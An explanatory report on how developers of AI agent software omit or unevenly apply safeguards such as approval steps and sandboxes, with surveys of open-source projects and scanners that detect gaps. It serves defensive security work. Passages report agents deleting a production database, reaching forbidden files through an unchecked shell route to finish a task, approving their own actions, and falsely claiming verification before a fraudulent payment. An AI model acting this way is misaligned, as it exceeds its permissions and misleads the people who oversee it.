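# Using AI agents to find missing safeguards in the software that deploys AI agents

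## What a missing safeguard is and why absence is hard to detect

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, usually over many steps. The model can misread its task or follow instructions that a stranger planted in an email, so developers build safeguards into the ordinary software around it. A safeguard is any mechanism in that software that authorizes, limits, records or stops an agent's action. Developers sometimes leave a safeguard out, or build it into one part of a program and forget another part that lets the agent do the same thing.

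Researchers have begun to write tools that search for such omissions before they cause harm. Some apply fixed rules to source code, and others are AI agents that read a codebase and judge what it lacks.

### How a model's output becomes an action

A language model produces text, and another program has to read that text and act on it before it can change anything. The developer gives the model a list of tools, which are functions with a name, a description and blanks to fill in. A function that sends email, for example, has blanks for the recipient and the message. To use a tool, the model writes a request with the tool's name and the completed blanks. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, reads the request, runs the function and returns the result to the model as new input. Each use of a function in this way is a tool call. A tool call may only read something, such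 as a calendar, or it may have an outside effect, such as making a payment or deleting a file. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model decides in each round whether to call a tool, and the result feeds into the next round.

Ordinary code is in control between the request and the function. The harness can refuse the call, show it to a person, record it, or simply run it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explicitly states that isolation depends on the environment in which the harness runs and the controls someone has built around it, and that a harness does not inherently confine the agent.

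An inspector also cannot tell what an agent will do by reading one file. In *Agents as Software*, Barke and Murali (2026) point out that an agent's "program" is scattered across prompts, tool definitions, memories, policies and the code that coordinates them. In their hypothetical example, a prompt tells a shop's agent to issue refunds, but none of its tools can check whether the returned item has arrived. Neither the prompt nor the set of tools is faulty alone, but together they let the agent refund items that were never returned.

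### Safeguards in code and safeguards in words

Five kinds of safeguard are common. With approval, the harness holds a tool call until a person agrees to it. A sandbox is a closed-off environment, such as a virtual machine without network access, that limits what the agent's actions can affect without evaluating each one. A permission rule sets which tools, files or addresses the agent may use, through either an allow list (the harness refuses anything not on it) or a deny list (the harness refuses anything on it). A log doesn't prevent any action, but it lets someone reconstruct what the agent did. A step limit caps the number of rounds so that an agent stuck on a task eventually stops.

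Government guidance now recommends most of these safeguards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends mandatory human approval at decision points, deny lists, an approved list of tools, isolation and logs of tool use. It also recommends that isolated agents have no write access to the logs.

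Requiring more approvals is not always better, however, because people who face a stream of confirmation requests stop reading them. Doshi and colleagues therefore sort actions into four tiers. The software blocks some actions, requires others (such as emailing every attendee after a meeting moves), allows low-risk ones, and asks a person only about ambiguous or high-stakes ones. The absence of a safeguard is a gap only where somebody had reason to expect the safeguard, so letting an agent read a calendar without asking is not a gap.

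Each of these protections can be enforced in code or only stated in words. A harness that blocks a deletion until a person clicks "yes" enforces approval. A sentence in the prompt, such as "always ask before deleting a customer", relies on the model to comply, which it usually will. Doshi and colleagues give the example of a calendar agent that resolves a clash between a work meeting and a user's medical appointment, then reveals the nature of the appointment to coworkers in its notification email, with no attacker involved. They conclude that something independent of the agent must enforce the rules. OpenAI takes the same position and extends it to a second model that reviews the first one's actions. Such a reviewer can flag doubtful cases, but it should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

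Written instructions can also remove protection. Coding agents load files of standing instructions when they start work, and some of these files contain instructions to proceed without asking. Users can remove protection too. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, which comes from an open community of security specialists, many developers run coding agents with automatic acceptance switched on. The code still contains an approval step, but the agent doesn't wait for the user's approval.

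### One deletion, two routes

Suppose a company has an agent that can delete customer records. Employees talk to it in a chat window, and it also runs by itself every night. In simplified code, spread over four files:

```
# records.py
delete_customer(id):
    database.remove("customers", id)

# harness.py
run_tool(call):
    log(call)
    execute(call)

# chat.py
when an employee sends a message:
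    call = model.choose_call(message)
    if call.tool == "delete_customer" and not human_approves(call):
        stop
    run_tool(call)

# nightly.py
every night at 02:00:
    for call in model.plan("Remove inactive customers"):
        run_tool(call)
```

A route is one path through the software from an input to an action, and here two routes end in the same deletion. The route from the chat window passes through `human_approves`, but the nightly route, which the clock starts, does not. A gap is a place where an agent can reach a consequential action and an expected safeguard is absent or does not cover that route, so the gap in this program is in the nightly route, not in the deletion tool itself. Someone who searches the project for an approval function will find one and may look no further. Someone who reads only `records.py` will see an unguarded deletion and may wrongly report that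 employees can delete customers from the chat without approval.

`nightly.py` contains no visible mistake. To know that it is dangerous, a reader has to follow `run_tool` into another file and see that it only logs. If the developer had put the approval in `run_tool`, the same `nightly.py` would be safe. The safeguard might also be outside the source code, for example if the nightly job connects to the database with an account that lacks permission to delete.

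OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. In the example, the control would go inside `delete_customer` or in the database, because every route to a deletion passes through there, including any that developers add later. But nobody is available to approve deletions at two in the morning, so the job would have to queue them until people arrive or use a different safeguard, such as a cap of fifty records and a list of accounts that a person prepared beforehand.

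A route with a check on it can still have a gap if the check runs at the wrong time. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes systems that evaluate permissions once, at start-up, and then rely on the stored result. In its scenario, an attacker takes over a scheduling component in a customer-support system and uses the stored approval to reach account functions that should have required a new decision for each request. Barke and Murali note that a refund with a valid order number and a permitted amount is still unsafe if the agent can issue it before anyone has confirmed the return. They suggest that an analyzer consider every state the agent could be in and flag each path on which the action comes too early. Such a warning means that the software permits an unsafe run, whether or not one has ever occurred.

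### Where the expectation comes from

A missing check is harder to find than a faulty line of code because there is no code to search for. Almost every line in any program also lacks an approval check without needing one, so the absence alone doesn't indicate a problem. Finding a missing check therefore requires some statement of which checks should be present and where.

The simplest way to look for a missing safeguard is with a fixed rule, such as requiring an approval call before any function with "delete" in its name. The rule is easy to apply and gives the same result each time, but it misses a deletion function named `purge` and needlessly flags one that only deletes temporary files.

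A written policy fits the particular project better. If the policy of the company in the example forbids erasing a customer without a manager's consent, the nightly job is missing a safeguard, but if the policy is to erase accounts automatically after two idle years, the job may be working as intended. Such a policy has to be detailed before a program can check it. Barke and Murali's refund workflow requires that the order exists, the item is eligible, the return has arrived, the amount is valid and the customer has given any confirmation the shop requires. Many projects have no such written policy.

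Programmers faced this difficulty long before AI agents, since operating systems and websites also contain functions that should run only after a check. In 2001 Engler, Chen and colleagues argued in *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* that the biggest obstacle to finding bugs was not knowing which rules to check. Hundreds or thousands of people had written Linux with little coordination and had documented almost none of their conventions. So the researchers inferred the rules from the code itself. If programmers follow a "lock" with an "unlock" in 999 cases out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the one exception is probably a mistake. They used one template to test whether a given security check protects a given action, by counting how often the check came before the action.

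To put the suspects in order they used a standard statistic,

z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is the number of places where the supposed rule applies, e the number that obey it, and p₀ the rate of obedience to compare against, usually 0.9. A high z marks a well-supported rule, whose rare violations deserve attention first. For 999 out of 1,000 it comes to about 10.4. The approach, together with a related search for outright contradictions in code, turned up hundreds of errors in Linux and another operating system, OpenBSD, and many of the reports led to immediate repairs. Later researchers applied the same idea to security properties in particular.

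Comparison works less well on agent software because an agent may have only a handful of dangerous tools, whereas an operating system repeats its idioms thousands of times. If three out of four routes to a deletion require approval, z is −1, which is hardly evidence of a rule. In the example above, one route requires approval and the other doesn't, so counting can't show whether the chat route has an unnecessary approval step or the nightly route is missing a necessary one. Comparison fails completely if the developers never thought of approval, because no route deviates from the others. Engler and colleagues could assume that programmers are usually right, which is reasonable for a mature kernel but much less so for a young agent project.

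The remaining option is to have an AI model supply the expectation, so that nobody has to write the rule in advance. A model trained on a lot of software can recognize that `purge_inactive` deletes people's accounts, or that a function with an unfamiliar name is an approval step, and it can take the project's own documentation into account. But then the standard isn't written down anywhere, and it may change from one run to the next. Barke and Murali remark that conditions evaluated by a language model now take little effort to check but are still difficult to trust. A model may also treat `human_approves` as a real approval step because of its name, when the function always returns "yes".

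### What current guidance expects

The closest thing to a shared policy is the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks that OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 with input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies.

| Entry | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text turns the agent toward someone else's aim |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool to harmful effect |
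| ASI03 | Identity & Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with more authority than its task needs |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Outside tools, prompts or models bring in malicious logic |
| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | The agent generates or runs unsafe code |
| ASI06 | Memory & Context Poisoning | False stored content steers later tasks |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
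| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident explanation leads a person to approve harm |
| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) ties most of its entries to incidents. For rogue agents, it cites an incident at the coding company Replit in which an agent deleted a production database. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) illustrates tool misuse with a case like the invented one above. A tool accepts the request "clean old items", an attacker's input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, and the agent deletes them and then emails the data out. Every call stays within the agent's permissions. The book's remedies include narrow scopes for tools, sandboxing, approval for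 each action, rate limits and complete logs.

The list is only a starting point for someone writing a scanner, because it classifies what can go wrong, while a scanner has to know which function needs which check. Some entries also describe problems that a search for missing code would largely fail to find. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, the approval step is in place, but a finance employee approves a fraudulent payment because the agent falsely reported that it had verified the policy requirements. OWASP's newer *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* may make it easier to work out where checks belong. It defines hooks in agent platforms through which developers can enforce safety policies while the agent runs. If platforms adopt it widely, scanners will have a standard place to look.

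### Scanners and how to measure them

A rule-based scanner searches code with fixed rules, without running the code or using an AI model. In the four files above, it might list every function that removes data and check for a known approval function on the path to each one. Whether it catches the nightly job depends on whether its rules trace calls between files. An agentic scanner is an AI agent that reads a codebase, follows its connections and judges whether a safeguard is missing. It could open `nightly.py`, look up `run_tool`, find the approval in `chat.py` and compare the two routes, but it might not take those steps.

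A finding is a suspected gap that either scanner reports and nobody has yet confirmed. Precision is the share of findings that are real gaps, and recall is the share of real gaps that the scanner finds. Suppose a codebase has 20 real gaps, and a scanner reports 25 findings, of which 15 are real. Its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Raising one tends to lower the other. If the same codebase contains 400 tool calls, and each gap concerns a different call, a scanner that flags every call has a recall of 100% but a precision of only 5%.

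Precision is easier to measure, because a person can check each of the 25 findings. But it depends on which safeguards are expected. Under the company's automatic-deletion policy, for example, a finding about the nightly job would be a false alarm. Precision also depends on how gaps are counted, since three unguarded jobs that call one tool may count as three gaps or as one.

Measuring recall requires a list of all the real gaps, but the five that the scanner missed produced no findings to check. Pooling the results of several scanners helps only partly, because the pool omits any gap they all missed, which makes each scanner's recall look higher than it is. Researchers can instead read a smaller codebase completely by hand, which is slow and fallible, or deliberately remove safeguards from working software and count how many of the removals a scanner reports. Removing safeguards gives them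 an exact list of the gaps they created, but these may be easier to spot than the ones developers leave by accident.

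## Which safeguards 157 open-source agent projects contain

The nightly deletion job was invented, but most real agent projects also have several routes to the same kind of action. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, examined how developers of 157 open-source agent projects restrict what their agents can do. They found safeguards in most projects, but often could not tell whether a safeguard covered every route to the action it was meant to control.

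### How the researchers chose and read the projects

The team searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for phrases such as "AI agent", "coding agent" and "browser agent", and added projects from curated lists. They repeated the searches in May 2026 and got 5,852 results, including duplicates. To qualify, a project needed at least 100 stars, which are GitHub users' bookmarks. It also had to connect to a language model, contain a runnable program, and give the model at least one way to act, such as editing files. Of the 157 projects that qualified, 42 automate software engineering, 31 are personal assistants, 30 are coding assistants, 21 do research, 19 operate a browser or computer, and 14 serve a particular field.

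Reviewers coded each project in four layers:

- execution surfaces, meaning the places where an agent can receive a request or affect something outside itself
- safeguards on those actions
- tests and evaluations
- risk scenarios, in which untrusted text or the agent's own behavior might reach a sensitive action

The reviewers had to base each label on something visible in the project, such as a configuration file or code. They also separated capabilities from safeguards, so command-line access counted as a capability, while an approval prompt before a command ran counted as a safeguard.

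In their section on threats to validity, Dai and colleagues say they used automated search and "LLM-assisted summarization" to find material to examine, then verified it by hand. Checking by hand can remove a safeguard wrongly listed in a summary, but it helps less when a safeguard in an unusual place is missing from both the search results and the summary. The counts of missing safeguards are therefore probably less reliable than the counts of visible ones. The team didn't calculate how often reviewers agreed, because the categories were still changing as they worked. Reviewers settled disagreements by discussion.

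### What the reviewers found

Of the 157 projects, 148 let the agent run commands on a computer. Among those 148, the reviewers found approval controls in 137 (92.6%), sandboxing in 103 (69.6%) and permission rules in 98 (66.2%). That leaves 11 projects with no visible approval control and 45 with no visible sandbox. Based on these totals, between 42 and 98 projects have all three safeguards.

The counts by Dai and colleagues for other powers look similar. A dash marks a combination that they did not report.

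| What the agent can do | Projects | Approval controls | Sandboxing | Permission rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands | 148 | 137 | 103 | 98 |
| Reach files | 153 | – | 107 | 101 |
| Reach passwords and keys | 155 | 142 | 107 | 102 |
| Use the network | 156 | 143 | – | 102 |
| Gain new tools from plugins | 144 | 135 | – | 98 |
| Operate a browser | 119 | 110 | – | 86 |

"Approval" here includes any explicit grant required before a powerful action, whether a person clicks "yes" or another program presents an access token. For example, Cherry Studio requires a token for sensitive parts of its programming interface, and Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, asks its user to confirm actions. The 137 projects in this category therefore do not necessarily require a person to agree before a command runs.

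Protection for passwords and keys was the weakest of the direct controls on what agents can reach. In 56 of the 155 projects where an agent might reach these secrets, the reviewers found no mechanism for managing them or removing them from logs and outputs.

### Several routes to the same power

In 152 of the 157 projects, the agent has more than one route to similar power. Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a shell (the program that runs typed commands), file tools, a browser, web tools and add-on servers. Dai and colleagues conclude that developers often apply controls unevenly across such routes, which they consider a bigger problem than a general lack of controls. The figure of 152 includes every project with several routes to protect, whether or not it has a confirmed gap.

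The other totals also don't show how many routes are unprotected. The share of projects with approval controls is nearly the same for each power, at 92.6% for commands, 91.7% for the network and 92.4% for browsers. One would expect such similar figures if the reviewers credited a project for any approval control they found, whether or not it covered the power in question. The evidence for uneven coverage therefore comes mostly from the individual cases.

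Dai and colleagues grouped these cases into eight "risk chains", in which steps that are ordinary by themselves could together lead to a harmful action. In the "mode-switch-to-privilege chain", the software checks an action when a person is using the agent interactively, but the agent can take the same action in another mode, such as an automatic one. The nightly deletion job is an example. The reviewers recorded this chain in 123 projects. Of these, 114 have approval controls, but that is only limited reassurance because the controls might not apply in every mode.

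Google has confirmed and fixed a case of this kind in Gemini CLI, described in the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). A project folder can contain configuration files that change what the agent does. In interactive mode, earlier versions loaded these files only after the user marked the folder as trusted. In "headless" mode, used for automated jobs with no user present, they trusted the folder automatically. In a related flaw, the agent ignored the user's detailed list of permitted commands when running in a mode that skips confirmations. The advisory rates the problem 10, the maximum severity score. An April 2026 update made headless mode follow the interactive rule. The update also broke some automated jobs until their owners changed the settings. A reviewer could correctly have labeled Gemini CLI as having a trust check both before and after the update.

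*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) measures the same problem in widely used coding agents. The built-in web-fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI check the destination, but a shell command can reach it unchecked. In another test, agents were asked to write a file outside the project folder. With approvals switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still checked the location, but the shell did not, and the model reached the forbidden location through the shell in all five runs. An agent can take an unprotected route simply because it is trying to finish its task.

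In another chain, outside text from a web page, file or tool output enters the agent's context and influences a later command or disclosure. Dai and colleagues recorded this "untrusted-context-to-action chain" in 45 projects, of which 39 had approval controls and 27 had permission rules. Forty-five seems low given that 119 projects can expose a browser session to the agent, perhaps because a text's influence is hard to trace by reading code.

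Dai and colleagues present these risk scenarios as situations that somebody should review, and none is a confirmed vulnerability. Some look serious. In one project, a request that requires no login can lead to commands running on the host computer, and the reviewers found no matching sandbox. But the safeguard may exist outside the repository, for instance in a hosting service.

Their main recommendation, much like OpenAI's, is to attach controls to the action or asset that needs protection, not to each interface. They also recommend giving each powerful route a test that fails if someone removes the route's safeguard.

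### Whether the safeguards work

A label means that a mechanism is visible in the repository, not that it works. A sandbox setting gets a label even if users normally leave it off, and so does an approval function with a bug. Tests are some further evidence, because they show that a developer at least tried to check the mechanism.

Dai and colleagues found ordinary software tests in 137 of the 157 projects and security or safety tests in 95. For example, Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser, has tests to confirm that forbidden sites stay blocked and that password fields are removed from the page data. Seventy-eight projects have evaluations, benchmarks or similar exercises, which can show what the model does over several steps.

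Only 8 projects have prompt-injection or adversarial tests, which check whether hostile text can make the agent act against its user's wishes. Among the projects that Dai and colleagues considered exposed to this problem, 97.8% had no such test. An ordinary test might confirm that an approval prompt appears when the model requests a deletion, but it wouldn't show whether a planted instruction could lead the model to delete the same record by a route that doesn't require approval.

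A project can also have tests that are not thorough. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the harness the developers' own tests exercise in 10 large open-source agents. It concentrated on the code that depends on the model's output, where an unexpected response can cause trouble. On average, the tests ran 44% of the lines in that code. They caught about a third of the small artificial faults that the researchers inserted.

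Coverage varied widely between projects. Tests ran 93% of these lines in Kimi Code, 28% in Browser Use despite its security tests, and only 5% in RD-Agent. Code that guards tool calls and enforces policies generally had better coverage than code that coordinates the agent's work, so safeguards seem to be among the better-tested parts of these programs. Xiong and colleagues also built a tool that uses a language model to write more tests. It found 122 bugs of many kinds in the agents' harnesses, not only faulty safeguards. Developers had confirmed 69 of them by the time the researchers submitted the paper.

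Direct attempts to bypass a safeguard are more informative than labels or coverage. In mid-2026 the security company Adversa AI surveyed 11 popular open-source agents and found ineffective command filters in 10 of them, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Reviewers can also apply a stricter standard, without attacking the systems, by counting safeguards enforced in code separately from those that depend on the model. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) graded 26 systems this way, all of which use AI agents to trade options, a type of financial contract. Of the 22 systems that can place orders, 10 enforce a limit outside the model before a trade goes through, and 17 of all 26 can trade without any mandatory human step. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for the 157 projects, because the software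 and the safeguards differ.

### The human role in production systems

Open-source projects with 100 stars may be less mature than commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) analyzed 21 widely used agent systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. All 21 involve people in security in some way. Sixteen let people set boundaries on what the agent can reach, 15 request approval while the agent is running, and 14 let people write policies for it.

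Six of the 21 systems have a human role but no approval step at run time. In those, a person sets limits or writes rules beforehand instead of reviewing each risky action. By Wang and colleagues' count, 5 of 14 written-policy layers in production rely only on the model following instructions in its prompt.

Approvals can also weaken with use. A single request to reorganize some code can produce dozens of prompts in Claude Code, and many systems offer an "always allow" button to reduce the interruptions. Each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking, and users rarely narrow it again. A sandbox can reduce prompts without this widening, because the harness can automatically approve actions that stay inside it. Anthropic reports that this cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but the approach depends on someone having set the sandbox's boundaries correctly.

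Wang and colleagues relied on public documentation, so they may have missed internal controls, and they could not confirm that the documented ones work as described. Their statement that no deployed system trusts a language model alone to determine whether an action is safe soon needed qualification. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in late May and early June. They set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, but Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without notifying them. They could turn this off only by blocking the tool completely. Codex also had an AI reviewer, but it was off by default and users could disable it at any time.

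Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT's modes differed too. In ordinary chat, it asked for approval before every action that a permission setting covered. In agent mode, where the model operates a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions for that browser, and the agent used it to access Gmail without asking.

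## Rule-based scanners that list unguarded tool calls

Dai and colleagues could tell that most projects had an approval control somewhere, but not which commands it covered. Finding that out requires checking each dangerous operation in a project, which a program can do faster than a person. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a rule-based scanner for this kind of work. The tool, Agent Audit, has 57 rules and scans about 25,000 lines of code per second, so a developer can run it after every change.

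### How Agent Audit reads a project

Agent Audit sorts a project's files by type and passes them to four scanners, which handle Python code, credentials, configuration files and privileges.

The Python scanner first turns each file into a syntax tree, a structured version of the code that separates a function's name from its inputs and from the calls inside it. It then looks for functions that the developer has offered to the model as tools. Most developers build agents with a framework, which is a library of ready-made parts such as LangChain or CrewAI, and frameworks usually have them mark a tool with a label on the line above it. Agent Audit recognizes 12 forms of this marking. A simple invented example would be:

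```
@tool
def convert_image(filename):
    command = "convert " + filename + " picture.png"
    subprocess.run(command, shell=True)
```

The model fills in `filename`. If planted text causes it to supply a file name followed by a second command, the computer will run both commands.

To catch this, Agent Audit traces data through the function in four stages:

1. It marks certain values as untrusted, including a function's inputs, the model's output and the contents of web requests.
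2. It builds a graph of how values pass from one variable to another, in this case from `filename` to `command`.
3. It looks for code that checks or cleans the value along the way.
4. It searches the graph for a path from an untrusted value to a dangerous operation, such as `subprocess.run`, which starts another program.

The example has such a path, so Agent Audit reports a finding and gives it a confidence score. The score starts at 0.90 for code inside a tool and 0.55 for code in an ordinary function, and Agent Audit multiplies it by 0.20 if the code checks the value. Agent Audit recommends blocking the change at 0.92 or above, warns from 0.60, reports the finding as information from 0.30, and hides anything lower. Without other adjustments, the image tool scores 0.90 and gets a warning. If the developer wraps `filename` in `shlex.quote`, which makes the computer treat it as a single piece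 of text, the score falls to 0.18 and Agent Audit hides the finding. But Agent Audit also accepts `isinstance` as a check, which here could only confirm that the file name is text. A malicious file name would pass that check, so the scanner could hide a real gap.

The credential scanner searches for passwords and access keys with more than 40 text patterns. It then measures how random each match looks, using Shannon entropy,

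H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the string that character i makes up. The placeholder `xxxxxxxx` has an entropy of 0, while eight different characters have an entropy of 3 bits. Agent Audit discards matches with low entropy and lowers its confidence in matches from test and example files.

The configuration scanner reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. These files list the servers an agent connects to and what each server is allowed to access. Agent Audit flags risky entries, such as a server that can read too much of the disk or one from an unverified source. The privilege scanner looks for code and settings that give an agent too much power over the computer it runs on, such as permission to run administrator commands without a password.

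### Which rules look for something missing

Most of these rules detect a bad pattern, meaning something present that shouldn't be, like a password in a file. Four of the rules that Zhang and colleagues describe detect an absence:

- an MCP server without a sandbox
- an MCP server without authentication, so that it doesn't check who is connecting
- a tool that doesn't validate its text inputs
- code that starts another program without a sandbox

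They also demonstrate a search for missing authentication between agents and for loops without a limit.

A configuration file has a predictable place for a sandbox setting, so a program can detect when it is missing. The input rule needs another condition, because nearly every tool accepts text and most of that text is harmless. Agent Audit therefore applies the rule only when the text reaches a dangerous operation.

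None of the individually described rules checks whether a person approves an action. Agent Audit would also have trouble with the nightly deletion job from the earlier example, because it traces data only within a single function, and the job's plan, the harness and the deletion are in three different files. In JavaScript and TypeScript, it only searches for text patterns.

### The authors' own benchmark

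Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 code samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. Some samples reproduce published vulnerabilities in LangChain, and others imitate attacks through MCP files or weaknesses found in working agents. For comparison, the researchers also ran Semgrep and Bandit, two scanners for ordinary software.

| | Agent Audit | Semgrep | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
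| Vulnerabilities found | 40 | 10 | 11 |
| Vulnerabilities missed | 2 | 32 | 26 |
| False alarms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall | 95.2% | 23.8% | 29.7% |
| Precision | 87.0% | 100% | 100% |

Agent Audit found 40 of the 42 vulnerabilities (95.2% recall), and 40 of its 46 findings were correct (87.0% precision). Bandit's published recall is 11 out of 37 (29.7%), because its found and missed vulnerabilities add up to only 37. Its recall out of all 42 would be 26.2%, which doesn't change the ranking.

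Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from the choice of vulnerabilities. Ten of the 42 concern MCP configuration, which the other two scanners don't cover. Twelve are exposed credentials, of which Semgrep found one and Agent Audit found all but one, which was in a text document. Assuming that these groups don't overlap, Semgrep found 9 of the other 20 and Agent Audit found 19, missing a background process for which it had no working rule. Agent Audit's lead on these 20, which are closer to Semgrep's purpose, is about two to one, compared with four to one overall.

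All six false alarms came from the configuration rules. Agent Audit also found all 10 real configuration problems, so its precision on configuration was 10 out of 16, or 62.5%. Two of the four absence rules are configuration rules, but Zhang and colleagues don't say which rules caused the false alarms.

With so few cases, the percentages are also imprecise. If the 42 vulnerabilities were a random sample, a standard calculation (the 95% Wilson interval) would put recall between 84% and 99%, and precision between 74% and 94%. But they aren't. The same team wrote the rules and built the benchmark, so a kind of vulnerability they had never thought of would be missing from both. On artificial test files, Agent Audit reached 100% recall and 98.5% precision, but its precision was more than 11 points lower on the more realistic samples. It may well drop further on whole projects, where most of the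 code is harmless and any harmless call could trigger a false alarm.

The benchmark is therefore reasonable evidence that Agent Audit catches the problems its authors had in mind, but weak evidence of how many gaps it would catch in an unfamiliar project. Running the tool on more code doesn't settle this unless someone checks the findings. According to USC's *agent-audit* website, a scan in March 2026 of 18,899 skills (files of reusable instructions for agents) produced 13,947 findings, but the website doesn't give the share that were correct.

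### Counts published by scanner makers

Other scanners come from companies and independent developers who have published counts of unguarded code. They have an interest in reporting alarming numbers, and no outside group has checked the counts below. But their definitions are public in varying detail, and differences between them explain most of the apparent disagreement between the counts.

Guarnelli, in *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos*, reported that 76% of tool calls with outside effects had no guard. Guarnelli built the scanner, diplomat-agent, which goes through the Python functions in a project and picks out those that write to a database, delete data, send messages, make payments, run code or start another agent. It then looks for any of six kinds of guard:

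- validation of the inputs, such as a maximum amount
- a rate limit
- a check of the caller's identity
- a confirmation step, which it recognizes by words such as "confirm" or "approve" in the function
- protection against performing the same action twice
- a limit on retries

Under this definition, a function with only a retry limit doesn't count as completely unguarded, but sandboxes and the harness's permission rules don't count as safeguards. Guarnelli also uses "tool call" to mean a place in the code, not an agent's use of a tool. The scanner's published steps don't include checking whether the model can reach a function, so the total may include code that no agent ever runs.

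Guarnelli estimates that 15–20% of the findings are false alarms, mostly because `.save()` sometimes saves a settings file rather than a database record. Even if all of these false alarms are among the unguarded calls, removing them only lowers the unguarded share from 76% to about 72%.

Guards in other functions are a bigger source of error. A later version, described in the *diplomat-agent* documentation, follows calls up to two steps away within the same package and checks decorators, which are labels that wrap extra code around a function. This version found no guard for about 71% of 6,529 calls in 16 projects. The share was about 62% in finished applications and higher in frameworks, which leave many safeguards to the developers who use them.

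| Project | Earlier count: calls | Without a guard | Version 0.5.0: calls | Without a guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 452 | 345 (76%) | 753 | 435 (58%) |
| Dify | 1,009 | 759 (75%) | 1,361 | 967 (71%) |
| PraisonAI | 1,028 | 911 (89%) | 1,281 | 1,106 (86%) |
| CrewAI | 348 | 273 (78%) | 425 | 317 (75%) |

The largest drop was in Skyvern, an agent that operates a browser. The newer version of the scanner also counted 301 more calls there, so better tracing may not explain the whole difference. In the other three projects, the share fell by only three or four points. Either those projects have few guards in nearby functions, or their guards are in places the scanner still doesn't check, such as class methods and other packages.

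Guarnelli made a separate scanner for TypeScript that looks for guards only in the function containing the tool call and in that function's decorators. Guarnelli's *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls* reports that 553 of 669 calls (83%) had no guard and that none had a "confirmed" control. The zero was unavoidable because a call counts as confirmed only if a developer has written the comment `checked:ok` beside it, and the three projects' developers had no reason to know the scanner's convention. Even where the comment appears, it records a developer's opinion, since the scanner doesn't verify the safeguard that the comment mentions.

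The highest share, 94%, was in the core packages of OpenAI's framework for building agents. Guarnelli attributes this to the location of the guards rather than to carelessness, since a framework's guards are meant to be in the surrounding software. In OpenClaw, an agent that runs commands and manages files, many of the flagged operations are the product's intended functions. Guarnelli describes the results as an inventory rather than a score.

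Matching by name also caused mistakes that Guarnelli later corrected. The scanner reported a deletion from an object called `SANDBOX_BACKEND_FACTORIES` as a database deletion because the word "sandbox" contains "db". It also counted functions that only look up a deployment's status as functions that publish software. In an early sample from OpenClaw, 30% of the findings were false alarms.

Results for another scanner, Inkog, are counted by project instead of by call. *We scanned 53 AI agent repos. 80% had security issues*, by a developer writing as cloakmaster, reports at least one finding in 42 of 53 projects and a critical one in 20. The most common finding was missing human oversight of tool calls that execute code, followed by loops with no exit. For this scan, Inkog translates the code into a common form and traces user input through the agent's model to a tool, without using an AI model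 itself.

The post doesn't define human oversight. Elsewhere Inkog describes the problem as "no human-in-the-loop for dangerous actions", and the tool directory Glama lists an Inkog function that checks whether a project's code matches its documentation, for example when the documentation requires human approval but the code has no approval gate. These descriptions suggest that Inkog looks for an approval step in the program, but they don't explain how it recognizes one or how far from the tool it searches.

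Inkog's *State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026) covers a larger sample of 391 projects, 85.2% of which had at least one finding. Infinite loops were now the most common type, with 3,312 of 8,050 findings. Inkog's check for human oversight failed 26.1% of projects. The sample had changed, so the new ranking doesn't mean developers had started adding approvals. The 85.2% figure counts a project with one minor finding the same as one with hundreds.

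### Why most projects have approval and most calls appear unguarded

Dai and colleagues found approval controls in more than 90% of the projects whose agents can run commands, while the diplomat-agent scanners found no guard of any kind on 71–83% of calls. Both can be true because the first figure is a share of projects and the second is a share of calls in the code.

Suppose two projects each have one approval check and 100 calls that delete or send something. In the first, the check is in the harness, and every call must pass through it. In the second, the check is in the chat window, and a nightly job bypasses it. Only the second project has a gap, but a reviewer working by project would record both as having approval, and a scanner that looks for guards only in or near each function would list all 100 calls in both as unguarded.

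Architecture therefore affects the scanner's result as much as safety does. A developer who puts one approval check in the harness, where it applies to every tool, may get a worse result than one who copies a retry limit into every function. For the same reason, a figure like 76% isn't the share of actions an agent can take unchecked. That share depends on which calls the model can reach and on every safeguard along each route, and neither kind of count measures both.

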